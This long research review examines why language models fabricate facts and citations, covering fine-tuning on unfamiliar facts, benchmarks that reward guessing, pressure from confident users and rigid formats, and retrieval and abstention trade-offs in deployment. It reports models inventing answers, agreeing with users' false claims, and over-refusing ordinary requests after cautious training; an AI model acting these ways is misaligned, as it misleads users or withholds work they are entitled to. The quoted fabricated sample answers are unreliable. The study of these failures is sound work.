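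A developer who doesn't want the model to learn any new facts can instead freeze most of it during training. When training changed only the attention layers, which move information between words, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept its old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers had to restrict training further, to a single component of those layers.

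Most real fine-tuning data are not lists of facts, so the researchers tested whether the same thing happens with ordinary instruction data. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. Accuracy on old facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below its peak with self-distillation. But the peak for ordinary fine-tuning came partway through training, and final accuracy was only 2.6 points below the base model's, a difference of about six questions on a 229-question test. This is weak evidence that ordinary instruction data make a model forget much.

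### When a whole type of fact is new

The overall share of unknown facts may matter less than how they are distributed. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built Biography-Reasoning, a dataset of 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first trained a Qwen model on rephrased biographies of 2,000 of these people. They kept half of the 2,000 for testing, so the model had seen them only in the biographies, and used the other half as familiar examples in fine-tuning. The remaining 1,000 people were unfamiliar to the model.

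When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute, such as a person's university, were about people unfamiliar to the model, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for familiar people. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata. These drops appeared after three passes through the data, so stopping training early does not fully prevent them.

The researchers then varied the share of unfamiliar people for one attribute from 5% to 100%. In one version they kept the familiar examples of that attribute, and accuracy declined slowly until unfamiliar people dominated. In the other they removed the familiar examples, and accuracy fell severely even with few unfamiliar people. At the 5% setting, the unfamiliar facts made up less than 2% of the training set in both versions. Removing the familiar examples also takes away practice in recalling that attribute,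 which may explain part of the difference. Still, a small batch of facts of an entirely new type appears riskier than the same number mixed in with familiar facts of the same type.

Dang and colleagues also found that the spread of the damage depended more on a question's wording than on its meaning. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unfamiliar people and tested it on variants of those questions. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on variants with similar wording, even if they asked for something different, but by only 6 to 7 points on variants with different wording, even if they asked for the same thing.

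Learning about unfamiliar people weakened the model's attention to the person's name just before it answered. Larger drops in attention came with larger drops in accuracy. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to what it had been reduced the damage. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2024 study by Ghosal and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts could suppress subject-specific cues and lead to generic but plausible answers.

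An answer that depends little on the name in the question is close to Kang's blind guess. The same change in the model may therefore partly explain both why it loses facts it knew and why it makes up answers it doesn't know.

The lost facts also seem to remain in the model, so much of the damage is probably a failure of recall. When Dang and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar people first and familiar people last, its accuracy recovered almost to the level of a model trained only on familiar people. It did not when the same examples came in random order. The recovery extended to attributes that the final examples did not cover, which would be surprising if training had erased those facts.

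### Training only on what a model can recall

Developers can keep unfamiliar claims out of the training data instead of repairing the damage afterward. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compare several ways to do this, which they call knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. They used 3,468 prompts with crowd-written responses, a realistic but small instruction dataset.

Their best method, Recall Rewrite, has a second language model split each response into separate claims and write five questions about every claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen 3 4B, this removed about a fifth of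 the claims that require knowledge and turned 302 responses into refusals.

The method removes true statements as well as false ones. One response correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The rewriter deleted this figure because the base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The test for recall is also imperfect. For 19% of the deleted claims, the base model never gave a contradicting answer but gave too few supporting ones.

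Becker and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models about 500 varied real-world subjects, from computing to geography, and for biographies of 500 people. An automated check compared each claim in the answers with web pages or Wikipedia:

| Qwen 3 4B | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Supported, as share of claims checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied subjects, ordinary fine-tuning | 2 | 8,059 | 77% |
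| Varied subjects, Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84% |
| Biographies, ordinary fine-tuning | 4 | 5,061 | 36% |
| Biographies, Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56% |

The share of claims with support rose, but their number fell, by half in the biographies. Roughly 12 of the 20 points gained in the biographies come from declining to write about obscure people, and 8 from making fewer false claims about the 248 people whom both models wrote about. For those people, the share was about 49% for the ordinary model and about 56% with Recall Rewrite. The gain was smaller for the varied subjects, and about two-thirds of it comes from better answers.

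Most of the more cautious model's refusals were justified. It refused to describe 252 people. The ordinary model wrote about 248 of them, and for 224 of those, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, the ordinary model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. But the more cautious model also refused to describe the drug Lovenox, even though all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were supported.

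A further experiment tested the effect of unfamiliar claims using three training sets with the same prompts, the same 1,777 answered examples and the same 302 refusals. The claims requiring knowledge were all known to the base model in one set, half known in another and all unknown in the third. After training on the all-known set, the model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. It refused 13 after training on the half-known set and 4 after training on the all-unknown set. The share of supported claims was 52% with the all-known set and 39% with each of the other two. The answers in the all-known set were also longer, which may have affected the results.

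This is the best evidence in these studies that models copy the behaviour in their training data. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other examples stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse widely when asked about obscure people. Kang's experiment with randomly placed "I don't know" labels supports the same conclusion. Examples of refusal have little effect if the rest of the training data show the model answering questions beyond its knowledge.

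Replacing the crowd-written responses with the base model's own, an older remedy, did not help. The researchers suggest that the base model's responses may also contain false claims, which fine-tuning on them may reinforce.

### What this explains about subjects

Forgetting can explain only a small part of the gaps between subjects, because models fabricate most about little-known people, papers and court rulings, and they often couldn't have given the right answer even before fine-tuning. Forgetting may widen the gaps somewhat, because models lose half-known facts more easily than well-known ones, and rare facts are more likely to be half known.

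Interference and copied behaviour would also produce different patterns of errors. Interference should lower accuracy on questions that resemble the fine-tuning material or involve similar names. A model fine-tuned on a company's list of small Italian suppliers might get worse at questions about other Italian firms but no worse at chemistry. Copied behaviour should make a model more likely to answer questions it doesn't know the answer to, whatever the subject.

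Fine-tuning can increase fabrication more in some subjects than in others even if it makes a model equally prone to guess in all of them. Suppose that when a model doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 50% of the time and declines the rest of the time. Fine-tuning then raises this hallucination rate to 90% in every subject without changing accuracy. In a subject where the model gets 90% of questions right, wrong answers rise from 5% to 9% of all questions. In a subject where it gets 30% right, they rise from 35% to 63%, even if the fine-tuning data contains nothing about that subject.

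The harm could be larger in some subjects because their fine-tuning examples probably contain more unfamiliar facts. In the questions that Gekhman and colleagues sorted, 5% of the answers about which country a place is in were unfamiliar to PaLM 2-S, compared with 53% of the answers about birthplaces and 68% of those about the performers of songs and other works. A thousand correct biographical answers may therefore add ten times as many unfamiliar facts to a training set as a thousand answers about countries.

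None of these five studies measured either effect by subject in a deployed model. Becker and colleagues come closest, because they also tested publicly released versions of Qwen 3 and OLMo 3, but they don't break down each test's results by subject. In their tests of OLMo 3 7B, later training increased both refusals and the share of claims that had support. The version released after supervised fine-tuning refused 9 of the 500 biographies, and 31% of its claims had support. After training on pairs of better and worse responses, the model refused 200. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, it refused 229, and 52% of its claims had support.

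Some developers may also have removed part of the problem. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 that matched what the model had learned in pretraining. To find out how much unfamiliar facts still contribute, a developer would have to fine-tune the same base model with and without them, put both versions through the rest of training, and compare their errors in each subject.

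## Does pressure to give what was asked for cause fabrication?

Pressure to answer causes fabrication. A model under pressure gives false answers to questions it could have declined, and sometimes to questions it can otherwise answer correctly. The pressure comes from training and tests that reward guessing, from the way people word their requests, and from subjects that call for exact details, such as case citations. A general habit of guessing can't by itself explain why models fabricate more in some subjects than in others, because guessing produces false answers only where the model lacks the right one. The demand for exact details varies by subject, so it could explain part of the difference, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

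### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that declining is then never the best strategy. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, which is above zero however small *p* is. For example, a model with no information about people's birthdays that guesses a date for each of 365 people should gain about one point, with no penalty for the 364 or so false dates.

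Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 test questions correctly without guessing. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets two of them right. If the test counts only correct answers, the second model scores 62 and the first scores 60, even though the second made 38 false statements. A developer who uses this test to choose between two versions of a model will choose the one that guesses.

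Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used benchmarks treat "I don't know". Nine mark every response as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These include Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, but its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

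Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. They choose a confidence threshold *t* and set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, so the expected score of an answer is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *t*, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*.

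With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which matches a threshold of two-thirds.) If a model is 80% sure of an answer, the expected score for giving it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
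| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Some human exams have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks because they doubt that extra hallucination tests will change much while the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing useful can still expect a better score under ordinary marking if it guesses.

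The net score on AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, also gives some credit for abstaining. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%.

These weights discourage guessing more than they seem to. Take a model that gets 68 questions in 100 right and 22 wrong, and declines 10. It scores 6.8 points for accuracy and about 1.56 for its hallucination rate (22 wrong answers out of the 32 questions it didn't get right), for a total of 8.36. If it answers one more question and gets it wrong, its total falls to 8.21. If it gets the question right, its total still falls slightly, to 8.35, because the 22 errors are now a larger share of the 31 questions it didn't get right. A model with 30 right, 35 wrong and 35 declined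 gains by answering only if it is more than about 53% sure. Other parts of the index still give credit only for correct answers, including HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that counts for 10%.

### Does training make models overconfident?

The argument about marking shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but Kalai and colleagues have less evidence on whether training has taught models to guess. They rely partly on OpenAI's multiple-choice tests of GPT-4, in which the model's calibration worsened with reinforcement learning.

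This fits the argument, but it doesn't show that marking was the cause. Reinforcement learning changed many things about GPT-4 at once, and the raters who scored its responses may have preferred confident ones. The questions also had only the options A to D, so they don't show how often the model would have declined an open question about an obscure person.

People's preference for confident answers is a plausible rival explanation. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) compared models' resistance to hallucination with their popularity on LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' responses, and found that the most popular models were not necessarily the most resistant. Someone who doesn't know the subject can judge whether an answer is clear and complete, but not whether its dates are right. If such judgments are used in training, they could reward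 invented detail even when no benchmark does.

Later training can also reduce fabrication. Kalai and colleagues accept that it makes models repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Becker and colleagues found that each later stage of training made OLMo 3 decline more requests for biographies of obscure people. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't push every model towards guessing, and its effect presumably depends on which responses the developer rewards.

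### Brevity, false premises and confident users

The wording of a request also adds pressure, and researchers can measure its effect more directly because they can change a few words without changing the model. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 models in English, French and Spanish for *Phare*, a benchmark developed by Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems. Three language models judged each response, and the majority verdict counted.

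Some questions had false premises because the researchers took stories from satirical websites and ironic forum posts and asked about them as if they were true. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a French party, won the elections. The sample answer said that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni called the "Colère" plan. The answer added the country, the force, the agreement and its name to the question's premise of a foreign deployment.

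The researchers then varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Some versions were neutral, and others asked for short answers, for example "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by 20% in the worst-affected model.

According to Dora, a good rebuttal takes space, so a model that has to be brief can either give a short false answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful. This can't be the whole reason, since some rebuttals are short, such as "No country has such a plan." A request for a few words may also suggest that the answer is a name or a number, and it may keep the model from writing intermediate text that would have helped it recall the facts.

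Phare measures whether a response as a whole resists the false premise, so the result also doesn't mean that long answers contain fewer false statements. A long response has room for more names and dates, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models produced more false words in languages where their answers were longer. A developer who asks for brevity may therefore get fewer false details but more answers that accept a false premise.

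Another Phare test varied the user's tone but kept the false claim the same. The user asked whether the claim could be true, said that many people seemed to agree with it, or said they firmly believed it. Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting claims from more confident users, by up to 15%. Dora reports that Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models resisted this pressure, and suggests the weakness may come from training models to be agreeable.

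A model that rejects a claim when the user is unsure but accepts it when the user is confident has the relevant knowledge, unlike a model that makes up a birthday. The user's wording led it to accept the claim anyway. Pressure can therefore cause errors on questions a model could answer correctly, as well as turn abstentions into wrong answers. The test mostly used well-known myths and misconceptions, though, so it doesn't show how tone affects questions about obscure people or papers.

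*PhantomBench* comes closer to that case because its concepts don't exist, so no model can know anything about them. Asking models what a concept meant, instead of whether it existed, roughly doubled the error rate.

### Empty fields and minimum numbers

A fixed format can leave no place for "I don't know". Phare, by Le Jeune and colleagues, tested this with tools, which are programs that a model can run by filling in a set of values. A tool might need a person's first name, surname and age when the user has given only the names, and the right response is to ask for the age. Phare made requests harder in several ways, such as adding irrelevant information or requiring a conversion between units. Leaving out a value reduced accuracy the most, because models tended to invent it.

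More knowledge of the world would not solve this, since nobody could work out a stranger's age from a name. The form has a space for information that the request lacks. In other cases, the model might know the answer but not in the format the tool requires. One sample request is for Argentinian restaurants near Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, but the tool accepts only map coordinates. The sample answer gives a point about 260 kilometres from the town. If the tool had accepted place names, the model could have passed on "Kumbo".

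Requiring a set number of items creates a similar problem. Suppose a model can recall 12 real papers on one topic and five on another. If someone asks for eight papers on each, the model can fill the first list with real papers, but it has to invent three for the second list or fall short. If the request were for up to eight papers, the model could stop at five. The required number causes the three false citations only because the model knows too few papers on the second topic.

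Naser's prompt asked for at least eight papers, so a model that could recall fewer couldn't comply by citing only papers it was confident exist. The results don't separate the effect of the minimum from the effect of ignorance. The same applies to Zhong and colleagues' compulsory author lists. To measure the effect of a minimum, a researcher would have to ask the same model about the same topics with different minimums.

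### The exact details that a subject demands

Some subjects routinely require exact details. A lawyer needs the volume and page of a judgment, a doctor may need the code for a diagnosis, and a scholar needs the authors and year of a paper. A model can easily learn the formats of these details from thousands of examples, but the contents are largely arbitrary. The format of a legal citation doesn't help a model predict the page on which a particular judgment begins.

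Language models make more errors when asked for more exact answers, even if they have the same information. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A model with no information about someone's birthday will be wrong about 75% of the time if it guesses the season, 92% if it guesses the month and 99.7% if it guesses the day.

Suppose a model is well calibrated and is 95% sure of a case's name, 85% sure of its year and 30% sure of its page number. If it gives only the name and year, both will be right at least 80% of the time. If it gives the full citation, at least one detail will be wrong at least 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues want a model to give the most useful response that it is at least *t* confident is correct, and they call this behavioural calibration. With a threshold of 0.75, this model should give the name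 and year and leave out the page, even though a legal brief needs the page too.

The direct test of this idea would hold the model's knowledge constant and change only the form of the answer. A researcher could ask for the same judgments by name, by name and year, and by full citation, then count the false details and refusals in each version. Several experiments come close to this test but differ from it. Naser's control, for example, banned citations outright instead of asking for less exact ones.

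Lu and colleagues came closer in one respect, because they asked only about invented people and things. The models knew nothing about them, yet fabrication still varied with the kind of fact requested. This is good evidence that the demand matters when knowledge is equal. It doesn't show that exact identifiers are the worst kind, because the fabrication rate followed the linearity of the relation, which is a different property from exactness. For example, the instrument a person plays is not an exact identifier, yet a model can easily name a plausible instrument.

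In Born and colleagues' study, models invented codes for routine blood tests, which suggests that asking for an exact answer also contributes to fabrication. But a model that is familiar with a test may never have learned its code, so the missing knowledge could be as much the cause as the request for an exact answer.

Permission to decline doesn't always relieve the pressure, as DeepSeek-V3's three false dates for Adam Kalai's birthday show.

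### Changing how often a model answers

If pressure has a large effect, a developer should be able to reduce fabrication without teaching a model anything new. Two successive Google models show how large the reduction can be. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis measured accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The successor's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. That works out to 16 or 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. The two models presumably differ in other ways too, but it's hard to attribute the improvement to more knowledge when the newer model got slightly fewer questions right.

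The leading models in the autumn of 2026 differed even more widely. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis found the highest accuracy in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the lowest hallucination rate in Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The other figures in the table follow from the published accuracies, hallucination rates and net scores:

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
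| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 49% | 2% to 4% | 4% |

Argon is not in the top three, and the third-best net score is 46, so Argon's net score can be no higher than 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. It must have declined, or answered only in part, at least about half of them.

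Argon's low rate therefore comes with fewer correct answers. A person who put 100 of these questions to each model would get at least 19 more correct answers from Fable 5.1, but also 18 to 20 more false ones. The figures can't show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from knowledge, because Argon may decline questions it could have answered correctly, and some of Fable's correct answers may be lucky guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon still matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the broader tests in the Intelligence Index, and credits its gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

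Fable 5.1 had moved the other way from its predecessor. Using the earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, that is about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed level. If the gains came entirely from answering questions that Fable 5 had declined, about half of those extra answers were right. Such answers add nothing to the score when each wrong answer loses a point, but they raise it under ordinary marking, which doesn't penalize wrong answers.

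Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of abstention training, but a fine-tuning experiment by Gekhman and colleagues did. After being trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, the model gave one fewer correct answer for every five wrong answers it avoided. Its score per 100 questions would rise from −14 to 14 if each wrong answer lost it a point, but fall from 43 to 36 under ordinary marking, which counts only correct answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the change.

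These models all face much the same public benchmarks, yet their hallucination rates vary widely. This suggests that ordinary benchmark scoring encourages guessing but doesn't compel it. A developer can train a model to abstain more often and accept a lower accuracy score.

### Can pressure alone make subjects uneven?

A tendency to answer widens existing gaps between subjects even when it is equally strong in all of them. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right in one subject and 40% in another. With a hallucination rate of 69%, like Fable 5.1's, it gives wrong answers to 14% of questions in the first subject and 41% in the second. At Argon's 4%, those shares fall to 0.8% and 2.4%. The second subject has three times as many false answers at either rate, but the gap shrinks from 28 percentage points to less than 2. If the model were equally accurate in both subjects, the same tendency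 to answer would produce no gap.

Real models guess more in some subjects than in others, and a penalty for wrong answers can change which subject looks worse. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% sure of each answer about film directors and has no idea about village councillors' birthdays. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it should answer everything, and in 100 questions on each subject it will get about 40 wrong on directors and nearly 100 wrong on birthdays. If each wrong answer loses a point, it should still answer the questions about directors, because 60% is above the 50% threshold, but decline those about birthdays. It then makes about 40 false statements about directors and none about councillors, although it knows far more about directors.

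This result depends on the model's confidence being accurate. In Jiang and colleagues' test of rare diseases, confidence barely fell as accuracy dropped sharply. A model that is 60% confident but 5% accurate will still answer under a one-point penalty, and 95% of its answers will be false. The penalty therefore removes few errors in the subjects that produce the most. Better marking has to come with training that lowers a model's confidence when it lacks knowledge. Otherwise, models will learn to be cautious mainly in subjects where their confidence already falls in this way.

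A model can fabricate more in one subject than in another it knows equally well if people ask for different things in each. In the legal example above, a demand for page numbers in one setting but not in the other would be enough to create a gap. A gap could also arise if users sound more confident when asking about some subjects, such as diet or politics, than about others. Phare shows that this kind of pressure can make a model accept claims it would otherwise reject, but Le Jeune and colleagues did not measure whether the pressure differs between subjects.

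Pressure to give what was asked for is more likely to produce the largest gaps in fabrication, such as the one between famous and obscure papers, by turning missing knowledge into false statements than by acting alone. Zhong and colleagues made the same request for a list of authors for every paper, and the models got nearly all the names wrong for papers with two citations but most of them right for papers with 5,000. When a model's knowledge of two subjects differs less, the form of the request could matter as much as the knowledge.

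## What does uneven reliability mean for deployment?

An organisation that deploys a language model can't rely on one average score, because its users may ask about different subjects from the ones the test covered. It has to measure errors by subject, on questions like those its users ask. Search, abstention and cross-checking reduce the number of false answers, but each has drawbacks and none eliminates them. Many errors still get past the people who use these systems. By November 2026 a public database listed more than 2,300 court cases involving invented material, and researchers estimate that scientific papers from 2025 contain well over 100,000 invented references.

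### What an average score hides

A single error rate for "law" can combine very different rates for different kinds of legal information. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every statute and precedent that models mentioned in their written exam answers. The models got 66.9% of the precedents wrong but only 14.8% of the statutes. A firm that uses such a model to look up articles of a code will see far fewer errors than one that uses it to find precedents.

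The form of the task can matter as much as the subject. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lowest they measured. In Naser's citation audit, the same model had the highest fabrication rate of the ten tested, 56.8%. It still had the second highest, 22.8%, when Naser counted near matches as real papers. Jackson and colleagues told models that declining is better than answering wrongly, while Naser asked for at least eight papers. A developer who chose this model for its low hallucination rate and used it to compile reading lists would have been misled.

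Which model gives fewer wrong answers can also depend on the mix of questions. In a hypothetical example, two models answer questions about national law and local by-laws. When either model lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one 60% of the time. Model X gets 90% of the national questions and 30% of the local ones right, so it answers 6% of the national questions (0.6 × 10%) and 42% of the local ones (0.6 × 70%) wrongly. Model Y gets 80% and 50% right, so it answers 12% and 30% wrongly.

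A service for law students receives 90% national questions and 10% local ones. An advice line for tenants receives 20% and 80%. For model X, the overall wrong-answer shares are

- students: 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 42% = 9.6%
- tenants: 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 42% = 34.8%

| | National law | Local by-laws | Law students | Tenants | Test with equal numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 6% | 42% | 9.6% | 34.8% | 24% |
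| Model Y | 12% | 30% | 13.8% | 26.4% | 21% |

The same model gives wrong answers more than three times as often to the tenants as to the students. A test with equal numbers of questions would favour model Y, which is the better choice for the tenants but the worse one for the students.

The error rate can also rise after deployment without any change to the model. If local questions grow from 10% to 30% of what the students ask, model X's wrong-answer share rises from 9.6% to 16.8%. A deployer can calculate the new share from a log of users' questions, but only if they have measured the error rate for each subject separately.

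Each subject needs a reasonably large sample of test questions. A model that gets 5% of questions in a subject wrong still has about a one-in-five chance of answering 30 of them without an error.

### Do users notice the errors?

A false answer usually looks like a true one. Naser describes invented references as correctly formatted and suited to their context. They differ slightly from real ones, averaging 1.8 authors instead of 2.1, and 5% of them contain "et al." compared with 22% of real ones. A program that Naser trained on such features classified 79% of citations correctly, compared with the 58% it would have got right by labelling every citation real. Differences this small would hardly help a reader judge a single reference.

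Invented references are also scattered among real ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched bibliographic databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The growth in references they couldn't match came mainly from papers with a few such references, not from papers full of them. An author who checks only part of a list can easily miss the invented ones. If one reference in ten is invented, three checked at random will all be real 73% of the time.

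Knowing the subject probably helps people spot invented references. On the preprint site arXiv, senior authors on papers with invented references had 62% fewer earlier publications than senior authors on comparable papers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that less experienced authors find these references harder to spot because they know the literature less well. Less experienced authors may also use AI more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

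People who know little about a subject may also receive more false answers about it. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, found that legal search systems generally made fewer unsupported claims on questions typical of legal experts than on those typical of officials or ordinary citizens. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) offers a possible reason. People without a lawyer often describe their problem in everyday terms or start from a popular misconception, which a model may accept and build on.

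None of these studies measures whether people trust a model less in subjects where it is weaker. A direct test would give the same people answers on several subjects and record which answers they check. The errors that reach courts and journals show that users often fail to check, but not whether they check more in some subjects than in others.

### Search when the model's memory is weak

A system can look facts up instead of relying on the model's memory, but looking up everything takes time and money, and a poor search result can lead to a wrong answer where the model would have been right from memory. Mallen, Asai and colleagues, who built PopQA, proposed a compromise called adaptive retrieval. If the subject of a question is more popular than a set threshold, the model answers from memory. Otherwise the system searches for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. The researchers set a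 separate threshold for each kind of question, such as who directed a film.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions are about popular subjects and 400 are about obscure ones. The model gets 90% of the popular questions right from memory and 85% with search, because irrelevant text occasionally misleads it. On obscure questions it gets 30% right from memory and 75% with search.

| | Correct answers | Searches |
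| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory only | 660 | 0 |
| Always search | 810 | 1,000 |
| Search for obscure subjects only | 840 | 400 |

Adaptive retrieval does best in this example and uses fewer than half as many searches as always searching. A rule based on page views is accurate enough, but the model would answer obscure questions about famous people from memory.

In a newer approach, the model decides when to search, doing so when it would otherwise decline to answer. Jackson and colleagues argue that models with low hallucination rates suit this approach even if they know relatively little. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of their questions right, and its hallucination rate implies that it got about 22% wrong. It declined or only partly answered the other 62% or so, and a system could send most of those questions to a search engine. Grok 4 got 39% right but also about 39% wrong, which leaves only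 about 22%. A system would therefore have fewer chances to prevent Grok 4's errors by searching, because the model would answer instead of starting a search.

A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues point out that it has to understand the abbreviations in a question to write a useful query. Search may therefore help least in the specialised subjects where a small model most needs it.

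### What search leaves uncorrected

Lawyers have used commercial tools with built-in search for several years, so law offers some of the best evidence on how many errors remain. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These products have since changed, but newer tests still find many errors. Fan and colleagues, for instance, found a rate of about 30% for their best model with web search.

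Das and colleagues paired each of four language models with two search methods: BM25, which looks for shared words, and E5, which compares meanings. They asked the eight systems 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code, and checked every claim in the answers. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or didn't support. An unsupported claim may still be true, so these figures probably overstate fabrication.

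The system that combined GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest share of unsupported or contradicted claims in both areas of law:

| GPT-5 with BM25 | Claims per answer | Claims that failed the check | Answers with at least one failed claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection law | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |

The share of answers containing a failed claim is more than twice as high for data protection law as for the civil code, but the share of claims that fail is only slightly higher. This is mainly because answers on data protection law are longer and contain more claims. If claims failed independently at the per-claim rates, about 24% of answers on data protection law and 9% of those on the civil code would contain a failed claim, which is close to the measured shares. A deployer who counts only answers could therefore mistake a difference in length for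 a difference in reliability between subjects.

The best search method also depends on the model. Replacing BM25 with E5 raised the share of GPT-5's civil-code answers with a failed claim from 8% to 22%, but cut the share for Mixtral, an older open model, from 41% to 14%. Testing the language model and the search method separately would not have revealed this difference.

Search tools also make mistakes by leaving things out. Afane, Ouyang and Hariri (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested tools that compare statutes across many jurisdictions, a job that had taken lawyers months by hand. Westlaw's AI tool was accurate 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, both worse than a standard system that pairs a language model with search. The tools failed to find some provisions, misread exceptions and confused related legal concepts. When a tool misses a provision, a lawyer relying on it may wrongly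 tell a client that no such law exists, even though the tool fabricated nothing.

Search results are sometimes false. In November 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, a blog post quoting The Guardian, described a senior crown prosecutor in England who had cited a nonexistent case. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

Invented references in published papers may make this problem worse. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, to avoid flagging real but poorly indexed works. That rule is sensible today, but an invented title would also pass if enough authors copied it from one another.

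### Abstaining more often in some subjects

A deployer can have the model decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, and can set that threshold higher in subjects where the model's confidence is a poor predictor of whether it is right. In the earlier example, model X gives 90 right and 6 wrong answers per 100 questions on national law, so a deployer who wants no more than a tenth of the answers to be wrong needs no threshold there. On local by-laws, the model gives 30 right and 42 wrong answers, so 58% of its answers are wrong, far above that limit.

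Suppose the deployer raises the threshold for by-laws until the model answers only 15 questions in 100, with 14 right and 1 wrong. That prevents 41 wrong answers but also withholds 16 right ones. The service is now of little use to the tenants, because it leaves 85% of by-law questions unanswered, compared with 4% of national-law questions.

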